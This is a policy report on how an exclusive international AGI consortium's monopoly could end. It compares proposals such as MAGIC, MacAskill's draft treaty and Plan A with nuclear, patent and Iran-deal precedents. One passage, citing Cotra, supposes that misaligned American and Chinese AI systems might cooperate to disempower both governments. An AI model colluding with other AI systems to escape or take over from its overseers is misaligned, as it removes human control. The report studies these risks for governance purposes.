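# Ending an international monopoly on AGI development: sunset conditions and end states

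## The proposed consortium and what it would mean to end its monopoly

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give one international organisation the sole right to develop the most advanced systems and forbid everyone else from developing them. This report calls such an organisation a *consortium* and uses *exclusivity* to mean both the sole right and the ban. Supporters hope that a monopoly would keep companies and states from racing each other and give researchers time to learn how to control the systems. They have written much less about how, or whether, the arrangement should end than about how it should begin.

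No such consortium exists as of December 2026. Seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative that month, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), but the venture is non-exclusive. It is a non-profit laboratory with pooled public computing capacity. Libnanews's *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it also has €800 million of private commitments over five years. Its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, as Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* explains, but they claim no right to stop those providers from building the same thing.

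### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) cites OpenAI's description of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The philosopher William MacAskill, whose draft treaty appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), defines AGI more strictly, as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A treaty deadline that counts from "the development of AGI" could therefore start to run years earlier under OpenAI's definition than under MacAskill's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines *superintelligence*, a more advanced stage, as AI that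 can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend and no others. Much of the case for a consortium rests on the worry that nobody can yet do this reliably for systems far more capable than people.

A developer trains a model by running it over huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting it to improve its outputs. *Training compute* is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Treaty designers like this measure because it depends on physical chips, which inspectors can find and count, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A *compute threshold* is the most training compute that outsiders may use. Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips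 can run the model, and nobody can take back weights that have leaked or been published.

### Three designs for an exclusive developer

A pause on AI development or a worldwide cap on training compute applies to everyone. An exclusive-developer proposal exempts one organisation from such a limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists designs of both kinds, including the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an exclusive-developer proposal.

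Hausenloy and his co-authors describe MAGIC as a single, highly secure facility and the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI, though they also allow for a small network of coordinated laboratories instead. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a proposed threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and would later track advanced chips and restrict their export. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would stay legal. Members would share the benefits of MAGIC's discoveries.

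Hausenloy and colleagues say only that, in the long run, MAGIC would "lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation of advanced AI". They give no expiry date for the monopoly and no condition under which outsiders could resume development. The only adjustment they foresee to the compute threshold would make the ban stricter. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so MAGIC would lower the threshold over time and the ban would cover smaller and smaller training runs.

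The proposal does include a stopping rule for work inside the facility. Researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, try to prove them safe, and only then slowly make them more capable. If the proof failed, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The proposal does not lift the ban on others in the meantime, so a long wait would leave the world with no legal frontier development.

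Miotti and Wasil's companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), comes a little closer to describing how the monopoly could end. Under its proposal, MAGIC would make room for innovation once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. This sets a condition and identifies who would decide whether it had been met. But it could be read as allowing only MAGIC to go ahead or as allowing everyone to, and the two would need very different treaties.

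Andrea Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan in three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries should immediately adopt laws and institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, "Stability", international institutions, including a joint laboratory named GUARD, keep those controls from collapsing through rivalry between states or rogue projects. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is for the science and safe engineering of what the plan calls transformative AI under human control.

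ControlAI's stated aim is a response that solves the problem for *at least* 20 years, so the figure is a minimum for how long the prohibition must hold, not an expiry date. The institutions of Phase 1 have no fixed term because they are meant to last. Moving to Phase 2 depends on achieving a stable international system with rogue development under control, which might happen in year 12 or year 40. The plan's summary says that "humanity" would then build transformative AI, which could mean GUARD alone or GUARD and fifty companies.

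More recently, Miotti has put prohibition first, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A ban with no exempt developer would create no monopoly to end, leaving only the question of whether and when to lift the ban.

MacAskill's design is the one that schedules its own replacement. He takes its name, "Intelsat for AGI", and much of its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine founding members, led by the United States, would finance the project and hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. Other countries, including China, could join later. Forethought, the research group that published the draft in January 2026, presents it as work in progress and says in *The International AGI Project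 Series* (2026) that it does not currently plan to continue this line of research. The draft is still the most specific text available on how an exclusive developer might be replaced.

MacAskill's draft makes the whole treaty an interim arrangement. Its members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. They would therefore have only two years if AGI came in 2043, and the 2045 deadline would apply even if AGI had not arrived. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

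MacAskill's clause is weaker than a *sunset clause*, which ends a power on a date or event unless somebody renews it. The members must agree on definitive arrangements by the deadline, but the ban does not end then, and the draft has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree. The draft also does not limit what they may agree on, so the arrangements could open the field to everyone or make the monopoly permanent.

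He has two reasons for writing the treaty this way. First, he wants a monopoly mainly for breathing space during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems might do AI research themselves and progress might become extremely fast. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and he asks for "at least a short-term monopoly" to secure it. Second, he wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. A further reason for "explicitly interim" governance, from another note in Forethought's series, is that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

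The ban in this draft also has an exception. A member may train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure in MAGIC, if the organisation approves and inspectors can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The organisation may also change the threshold as it learns more about AI capabilities and as algorithms become more efficient. These powers would let it end most of its monopoly without amending the treaty, by approving many requests or by raising the threshold above anything outsiders want to train, but it could just as easily use them to extend the monopoly.

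### Four things that can end separately

A treaty that said only "The monopoly ends on 1 January 2040" could be read in two ways. One member government might take it to mean that the ban on outsiders lapses, which would allow many frontier developers, and its companies might start training frontier models. Another might take it to mean that the consortium must stop developing while the ban stays in force for everybody, which would allow no frontier developers, and treat those companies as lawbreakers.

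A clause avoids this defect only if it deals separately with the ban on outsiders, the consortium's own AGI development, the organisation itself, and its ownership of models and chips.

The *ban on outsiders* would probably exist in several legal texts. Hausenloy and his co-authors expect it to begin as national moratoria in the United States and a small group of other countries, which would later become the basis for a treaty. If the treaty expired, each moratorium could stay in force until that country's legislature repealed it. Restrictions on hardware could also outlast the ban. In MacAskill's draft, the ability to buy frontier chips is a benefit of membership, so a non-member could be legally free to train a frontier model and still be unable to buy the chips it needs.

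The same draft rewards countries for obeying the ban. A non-member that verifiably stays below the threshold and commits no aggression against members is "in good standing". It receives a share of the project's profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Once the ban is gone, staying below the threshold no longer makes sense as a test of good standing. Countries that gave up their own frontier programmes in return for these benefits would presumably expect to keep them, especially the sovereignty promise, so the drafter has to decide which benefits should continue after the ban ends.

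*The consortium's own development* can stop while the ban continues, as it would under MAGIC's safety rule. It can also continue after the ban ends. The consortium would then have a large advantage over newcomers, with years of unpublished research and probably more chips than any of them, so there might be little competition for some time even though it would be legal.

How far the two can diverge also depends on the kind of AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) sketches a tiered system in which only an international joint laboratory may develop very high-risk AI, and nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures are available. If those measures arrived, the extreme-risk prohibition could end and the laboratory's monopoly could grow, because the laboratory alone might be allowed to develop the previously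 prohibited systems. The paper attaches no such condition to the laboratory's exclusive role.

The organisation can survive the loss of both its monopoly and its research programme, for instance as an inspectorate. It can also close while much of what it set up carries on, partly because of the people who worked on the project. Scientists at MAGIC would sign non-disclosure agreements, enforceable by imprisonment, and non-compete clauses that keep them out of similar projects after they leave. Unless someone cancels those clauses, many of the people best able to do frontier research would be barred from it even after it became legal. MacAskill's project would have nearly the opposite problem. It would contract out the development, and he gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of possible contractors. The contractor's employees would have built the AGI, so when the ban ended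 it would already have expertise its rivals lacked, whether or not the organisation still existed.

*Ownership of models and chips* needs its own terms, and MacAskill's draft includes some. Intelsat for AGI would own the intellectual property in its work, including the models. Passing those rights to a private company and releasing a model's weights are separate major decisions that each need a two-thirds majority, and the draft ties neither to the 2045 deadline. The members could therefore replace the interim treaty without transferring or releasing any model. They could also release a model's weights years before the ban ended, which would let outsiders run a frontier system that they were still forbidden to train.

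Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting a model would require two thirds of them to agree. MacAskill intends these measures to protect against a founder, particularly the United States, trying to seize the project after AGI arrives. But if the organisation dissolved with no plan for its property, each founder would hold chips on its own soil, which it could use at once, and a fragment of the weights, which would be useless on its own. A country with half the chips would then have a strong motive to collect the missing fragments or train a replacement.

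## Choosing the end state: permanent, temporary or no monopoly

After dealing separately with the ban, the consortium's research, the organisation and its property, a drafter still has to decide what should replace the monopoly. There are five main options, including one in which nothing replaces it.

| End state | Who may develop frontier AI | What becomes of the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent sole developer | Only the consortium | It carries on |
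| Licensed field | Any developer that obtains a licence and keeps to its terms | It becomes the regulator, or makes way for one |
| One developer among several | The consortium and its competitors | It keeps its laboratory and loses its privilege |
| Open development | Anyone | It dissolves |
| Continuing ban | Nobody | It survives as an inspectorate, if at all |

The rows can overlap. A consortium could, for instance, keep its laboratory and compete in a licensed field.

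Which end state makes sense depends largely on where the danger comes from. It may come from the transition to advanced AI, when developers race one another and nobody yet knows how to align systems more capable than people. In that case, a monopoly could achieve its purpose and end. The danger may instead come from many people and governments having advanced AI. Even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, some owners would want to kill people and some governments would want to conquer their neighbours. Success in alignment research would not remove that danger, so the reason for the monopoly would remain.

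### The case for a permanent monopoly

The idea of permanent international ownership of a dangerous technology dates from the first year of the nuclear age. In January 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, to work out how to control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make bomb material and do all the research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as operating small research reactors.

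The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded that inspection alone could not work. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium, so inspectors would have to find out what its operator intended. A single uranium-enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, checking employees as well as instruments. Ownership by the Authority makes inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a "red light", and inspectors don't have to establish its purpose.

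An AI consortium would have the same advantage, because any large training run outside it is a violation while exclusivity lasts. Once outsiders may train frontier models under licence, inspectors have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, which makes the remaining rules harder to enforce. This counts in favour of a permanent monopoly, as does the consultants' point about expertise. They thought an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind the science and fail to recognise new ways of cheating, so they wanted the Authority to do the dangerous research itself.

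Barnard and colleagues planned a staged transfer to international control but no transfer back. They expected the monopoly's scope to change, however, because the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed" and the Authority would have to keep redrawing it in either direction. The monopoly could therefore shrink, activity by activity, without ever expiring. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and gave it no end date either (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

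The Baruch Plan failed. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The episode is good evidence of how careful people reasoned about permanence, but because the plan never took effect, it provides no evidence of how a permanent monopoly would behave.

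In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive the idea for AI under the name International Monopoly. It is one of four arrangements they think might work for military uses of AI. The others are a club of AI powers that keeps the technology from everyone else, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; verified limits on what anyone may develop; and dominance by whichever state or company gets far enough ahead.

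They argue that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than verified limits because nobody would have to judge each state's training runs. It could control the supply of advanced chips, much as the Authority would have controlled uranium. If the advantages of scale kept growing, its lead might become so large that no outsider would try to catch up. The monopoly would then need no enforcement and might well outlast the ban.

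They stop short of recommending it, and think it is too soon to tell which arrangement is most feasible. A rival might cheat, the organisation might seize power, or a group of states might capture it and shut the others out. They suggest remedies such as requiring keys from several major powers to start a training run, and putting the data centres where any major power could bomb them.

The analogy between chips and uranium is also weak in one respect, because the compute needed to train a model falls as algorithms improve. Barnard and colleagues could build their plan around uranium because no other natural material can sustain a chain reaction, and they saw no sign that this would change. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in computer vision halves the compute needed to train a model every six months. At that rate, developers would need about a thousandth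 of the compute after five years. A permanent monopoly would have to keep lowering its compute threshold, as MAGIC would, for as long as this progress continued.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is the most general argument for permanence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials, a few people would, and nobody could undo the discovery. Surviving such a discovery would take preventive policing and global governance far stronger than any that now exist.

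Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the image of an urn. If developers can always gain by building a more powerful system at some risk, then limiting their number only postpones the disaster. A sole developer still draws from the urn, but it can draw more slowly and might keep a dangerous discovery to itself. This helps only if nobody else can make the same discovery. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that if even modest AI lets a rogue group develop powerful bioweapons, a monopoly on the most advanced AI will not be enough, and the world will also need some form of global verification.

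This case for permanence depends partly on the balance between attack and defence. If defenders with frontier systems reliably closed each new vulnerability before attackers with slightly older systems could exploit it, the world could tolerate many actors having advanced AI. The case would also weaken if people could train dangerous systems on hardware too common to control, because a permanent monopoly would then lose most of its effect while still having all its drawbacks.

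### The case for a temporary monopoly

MacAskill argues for breathing space on the grounds that most of the danger lies in the transition. Once the intelligence explosion slows, or people have learned to live with its pace, there is less need for a monopoly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the history of nuclear weapons to describe how the danger could fall. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, an extra warhead added little to either side's security, and they could agree on cuts. Something similar might happen if researchers learned to align a broad class of AI systems. A developer that already had safe and very capable systems would gain little from building a riskier one, and so would have little reason to race. Nobody yet knows whether AI will follow this path.

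Even this hopeful version does not lead to open development. In this account, the nuclear cuts depended partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because each superpower might have wanted more warheads if it had faced more potential enemies. The AI equivalent would be a restricted club of several developers. A temporary monopoly would then give way to a licensed field or a few competing laboratories, and most of the world would still be unable to train frontier models.

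MacAskill also wants to avoid locking in major decisions, which is a separate argument that holds even if the danger never falls. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) explain that the governing board of the first AGI project would, by default, decide what the AGI obeys. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project would then choose whether to give any of that power back. They think designing a good government for such a world is very hard, and that people would do it better later, with help from AGI.

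Their own voting rules illustrate the difficulty. They would give member countries fixed, weighted votes so that no country could take control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by adding digital citizens. They admit the weights could eventually become very disproportionate. Members could tolerate that more easily for ten years than forever.

MacAskill and Hadshar also offer a very simplified model of the risk that a project becomes an autocracy. Suppose that a democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses at any time. A project led by one person then has a 20 per cent risk of becoming an autocracy. If four leaders from different countries would all have to conspire, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

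The model treats the four leaders as independent, although a single crisis could push them all the same way. It also covers only one moment. If new leaders took office every five years and the monopoly lasted a century, there would be twenty such groups. The chance that at least one group was wholly authoritarian would be 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^20, or about 3 per cent, roughly twenty times the risk from a single five-year term. On these assumptions, a multinational board makes a short monopoly look fairly safe, but the risk keeps growing if the monopoly never ends.

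Two findings should change the mind of someone who supports a temporary monopoly. If progress stayed gradual even after AI systems had taken over most AI research, governments could respond without the breathing space a monopoly provides. It would be worse if researchers solved alignment but ordinary people could still use obedient AI systems to make weapons that nobody could defend against. The temporary monopoly would then end with much of the danger intact, and its supporters would have to choose between extending it and replacing it with very strict licensing.

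### The case against any monopoly

Opponents of a monopoly often worry about a different danger. Some fear that too few actors would control advanced AI, while others fear the technology no matter who controls it.

Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, even though the top few companies are now within a few months of each other. A consortium would deliberately remove this competition, because the law would forbid anyone else to catch up. Its defenders can reply that several governments inside it would be watching one another, which is more supervision than most chief executives face.

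Competition between developers protects better against a takeover by people than against a takeover by AI. Cotra points out that rival armed forces are likely to depend on AI systems trained in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments.

Bostrom, whose urn analogy provides an argument for permanent control, has since proposed a way to spread ownership without a new international body. Under his 2025 open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world would buy their shares, and the host government would regulate them. Investors from any one foreign country might own up to 20 per cent. The companies would place data centres in several countries to discourage the host government from expropriating them.

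He argues mainly on practical grounds that law and custom already protect shareholders' property and today's industry already roughly fits the model, whereas an international AGI organisation would be largely untested. He also compares how equally different arrangements would spread ownership, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A nationalised American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because nearly 96 per cent of the world's people would have none. However, the comparison is with a national project, and a consortium with many member states might spread ownership more equally than either.

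Open global investment could produce a monopoly, since Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, governments would hinder the company's competitors and could waive antitrust rules so that it could buy them. Only the version with several companies addresses the worry about concentrated control of AGI, but Bostrom acknowledges that if one company refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it instead.

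The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a way to delay superintelligence without a monopoly. It is a detailed scenario of a recommended course of events, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Their action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 in the scenario. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

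Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how two governments that distrust each other could enforce the agreement. In the scenario, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models there, under a shared capability limit that the governments raise together.

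A consortium slows development by allowing only one developer. Plan A slows it by controlling the chips, so the number of companies using them matters much less. If that worked, nobody would need a monopoly to gain time. But Plan A moves much of the power from the developer to the two governments that set the limit. Other countries join later, as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Plan A also expects danger after the transition. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, because they still do not trust one another.

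People who oppose a monopoly because it concentrates power should reconsider if licensed competitors keep cutting corners on safety despite inspections. They should also count it as evidence against their view if a member of any multinational project tries to seize control and the other members stop it.

Another objection is to advanced AI in *any* hands, because a misaligned superintelligence would be no less dangerous if a treaty organisation had built it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that many of AI's most severe dangers arise during development, and that reducing the number of developers may not be enough to prevent them. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a prohibition now, before another warning shot.

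Barnard and colleagues answered this objection in the case of atomic energy. They thought dangerous work would become far less dangerous in the hands of an international body, because the danger came from national rivalry. This is convincing for plutonium, which does nothing until somebody decides to use it, but only partly convincing for AI. A consortium would remove the pressure to cut corners in a race, which could well cause accidents, but it would not necessarily know how to align a superintelligence. If nobody knows how, the consortium has to stop too, leaving a continuing ban.

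Such a ban would be hard to maintain. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers that signed the Biological Weapons Convention still had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated the convention. A cap on development might also hold rivals level just short of a breakthrough, which would tempt each to cheat. The reward for cheating would also be larger. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives a state little advantage while its rivals openly run frontier systems, but it might give a large one if nobody else had any.

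Not knowing what a technology could become is also a risk. Barnard and colleagues considered and rejected the suggestion that governments should bury atomic energy altogether. They did not want to lose its benefits, and they thought it would be dangerous to remain ignorant of what atomic weapons might become.

Supporters of the ban should be willing to reconsider if an alignment method kept working as systems became more capable, provided that researchers had tested it on systems well short of superintelligence. Supporters of the exempt laboratory should be equally willing to reconsider after bad news, especially a serious loss of control at a facility under no pressure to hurry, since that would show that racing was not the main problem.

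### Choosing when the danger has several sources

All these dangers could be real at once, and governments would probably have to sign a treaty before anyone knew which was worst. So it matters how easily they could move from one end state to another.

Open development is the hardest end state to reverse, because nobody can recall published weights or methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted something similar for nuclear science, urged Franklin Roosevelt to share atomic secrets with the Soviet Union. He hoped for an "open world" in which the absence of secrets would remove suspicion. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that if advanced AI makes mass destruction easy, a single sociopath could do terrible damage. Open development therefore suits only someone who is confident both that the danger ends with the transition and that defence will beat attack.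 Plan A opens the research but keeps control of the chips. Even so, a commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that people could undo full research transparency and would prefer plans they can amend later.

The people running a permanent monopoly may eventually have strong reasons to keep it, even though it looks easier to leave because its members need only license another developer.

Licensing leaves more room to correct a mistake in either direction. Governments could begin with very few licences, issue more if defences held up and withdraw some if they did not, although withdrawal would not erase what a developer had learned. A consortium might begin along the lines of the 1946 plan, under which the Atomic Development Authority would have made the dangerous material itself, "denatured" it so that it was hard to use in bombs, and leased it to outside operators. Barnard and colleagues expected about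 half of large-scale atomic power to come from the monopoly's plants, with the other half open to competition. An AI consortium could likewise keep training of the most capable models to itself while that remained dangerous, and let companies compete to build on restricted versions. This would do little for people who fear concentrated power, who would want several licensed trainers as soon as it was safe.

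Licensing also depends on governments agreeing on what to license. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the scenario details how national regulators would bind companies but includes no procedure for settling disputes between governments about what those regulators should prohibit. Under Plan A each government could cripple the other's economy, so they would badly need a milder way to resolve disagreements. Members of a consortium would at least already have a forum and voting rules, which they could use to agree on a licensing procedure before issuing the first licence.

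## Writing the expiry clause: fixed terms, renewals and conditions

Governments that agree on an end state still need a clause to bring it about. The clause can fail by opening frontier development while that is still dangerous, or by keeping the monopoly going after the danger has passed.

An expiry clause can take four basic forms. Under a *fixed term*, exclusivity ends on a set date. Under a *renewable term*, it ends on a set date unless the members extend it. Under *condition-triggered expiry*, it ends when somebody establishes that a stated condition holds, for example that researchers have solved alignment. The fourth form sets both a date and a condition, and exclusivity ends at whichever comes first.

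The clause also needs a *default rule*, which settles whether the monopoly lapses or continues if the members cannot agree. When members are divided, this rule can matter more than the expiry date. If a consortium of ten members needs seven votes to decide its future, and six want to keep the monopoly while four want to end it, neither side has enough votes. The monopoly then ends if the clause requires a vote to extend it, and continues if the clause requires a vote to end it.

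### Fixed terms and how patent holders stretch them

A patent is a familiar example of an exclusive right with a fixed term. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, members must offer at least 20 years of protection from the date of filing. The patent then expires without anyone having to certify that the inventor has earned enough or that competitors are ready. The inventor must publish how the invention works, so competitors can study it long before they may sell it.

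The drawback for an AI consortium is that negotiators must set the date using only what they know when they sign. If alignment research goes more slowly than they expected, the monopoly ends too early, and if it goes faster, the monopoly lasts too long. A patent term that is a few years too long or short mostly costs somebody money, but opening frontier AI too early might be impossible to reverse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly argues that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

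Patent holders have also found ways to keep competitors out for longer. American law can add up to five years to a drug patent to make up for time lost to testing and regulatory review, and the European Union has a similar extension. Companies also patent later changes to a drug, such as a new formulation or manufacturing method. AbbVie's main American patent on the arthritis drug Humira expired in 2016, but its later patents and its settlements with competitors kept cheaper versions off the American market until 2023.

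A consortium could keep its rules on chips and research in force after the ban on training expires. A fixed-term clause should therefore list every restriction that ends with the ban, and cover any that the members add later.

### Renewable terms: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Like exclusivity, it lets a few states keep a technology that all the other members promise not to acquire. The United States and the Soviet Union, its main drafters, at first wanted it to last indefinitely. Thomas Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989), recounts how other governments resisted. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to "an iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Switzerland thought an unlimited commitment was hardly conceivable in a field as fast-moving and unpredictable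 as nuclear science.

During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving. The negotiators compromised instead on a conference, to be held after 25 years, that would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

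The negotiators included no rule for deadlock. In 1988 India's prime minister and Nigeria's representative at the United Nations spoke of the treaty expiring in 1995. Graham argued that it would continue until a majority agreed otherwise, even if nobody attended the conference. He relied on the negotiating record, in which Egypt, for instance, accepted the clause only on the understanding that it could not end the treaty after 25 years. His reading is persuasive, but he was general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and his government wanted the treaty to last, although he wrote in a personal capacity. He also quoted another scholar, Fischer, who thought the wording was ambiguous and would let a majority end the treaty in 1995.

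The conference never had to test these readings. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) reports that many states without nuclear weapons feared a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying permanence to stronger reviews every five years and a set of disarmament goals, including finishing the text of a nuclear test ban by September 1996. Arab states obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Once states had agreed on this package, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, on the ground that a majority plainly supported it.

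The states without nuclear weapons had used their leverage well, but they could use it only once. After 1995 they could still complain at every review conference, but they no longer had an expiry date to bargain with. Negotiators did finish the test-ban treaty in 1996, though it has never entered into force.

For people worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, the NPT's permanence was a success. One specialist in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) thinks a single fixed-term extension would have been a "death sentence" for the treaty. But if an AI monopoly became permanent in the same way, it would be a serious failure for people who had accepted it because it was temporary. They could guard against this by allowing only fixed-term extensions, so that making the monopoly permanent would require a new treaty.

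A renewable term could end the monopoly too early or too late, depending on its default. If the term lapses unless members renew it, an unrelated dispute could block renewal and end the monopoly too early. Graham also worried that a known end date would press states to have weapons programmes ready for the day after, and AI developers might feel similar pressure. If the term renews automatically, as Italy proposed, the monopoly could last too long because members lacked the votes or the will to end it.

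### Conditions and backstop dates: the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The deal combined several forms of expiry, and later events tested most of them.

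One stage of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) depended only on a condition. Earlier UN sanctions would end once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had taken specified steps, such as changes to its enrichment plants and uranium stocks. Inspectors could check each step, and the IAEA made its report in January 2016.

Another stage, Transition Day, combined a condition with a date. Under the JCPOA's *Annex V*, it would come eight years after the deal's adoption, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material in Iran remains in peaceful activities". To reach that conclusion, the IAEA would have to assess the whole country, including anything it might be hiding, which is much harder than confirming that Iran has carried out a list of tasks.

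The condition could bring Transition Day forward but could not delay it. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began breaching its limits in July 2019. Three years later, the IAEA's director general said that Iran's programme was "galloping ahead" and that inspectors could see very little of it. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme nevertheless expired in October 2023, as USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* recounts. The eight-year term had ended, and the expiry did not depend on Iran's compliance.

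The European Union was due to lift its own proliferation-related sanctions on the same day, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*. It kept them, citing Iran's breaches. It could do so because its sanctions, unlike the UN restrictions, stayed in force until the EU repealed them. The American commitment was even looser, since the executive had promised only to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate". A consortium whose ban rested on national moratoria would face the same problem, unless each member wrote the treaty's expiry terms into its own moratorium from the start.

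"Date or condition, whichever comes first" therefore protects against keeping the monopoly too long, but accepts a greater risk of ending it too early. Forethought's draft treaty follows this pattern, with its deadline of 2045 or five years after AGI. A drafter more worried about ending the monopoly too early could write "whichever comes *later*". The monopoly would then last until the date had passed and the condition had been met, which might never happen.

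A condition with no date has the same weakness. It also depends on an accurate finding that the condition has been met, because a mistaken one would end the monopoly too early.

### What the snapback dispute reveals about defaults

The Iran deal also included a *snapback*, a procedure agreed in advance for restoring restrictions quickly. Any participating state could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, an arrangement known as a reverse veto.

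France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025. The resolution to keep sanctions lifted needed nine votes in favour to pass. On 19 September it received four, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations meeting record. If the Council had instead voted on whether to restore the sanctions, the nine opponents would have had just enough votes to pass the resolution, but China and Russia could have vetoed it, and the sanctions would have stayed lifted.

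The three European governments also faced a deadline for using the snapback, which was due to end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. China and Russia proposed a six-month extension to give diplomacy more time. The Council rejected the proposal on 26 September, again by four votes to nine, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Slovenia's representative wanted any extension to have precisely defined conditions. A consortium treaty could reduce this time pressure by keeping its snapback available while a dispute was under way.

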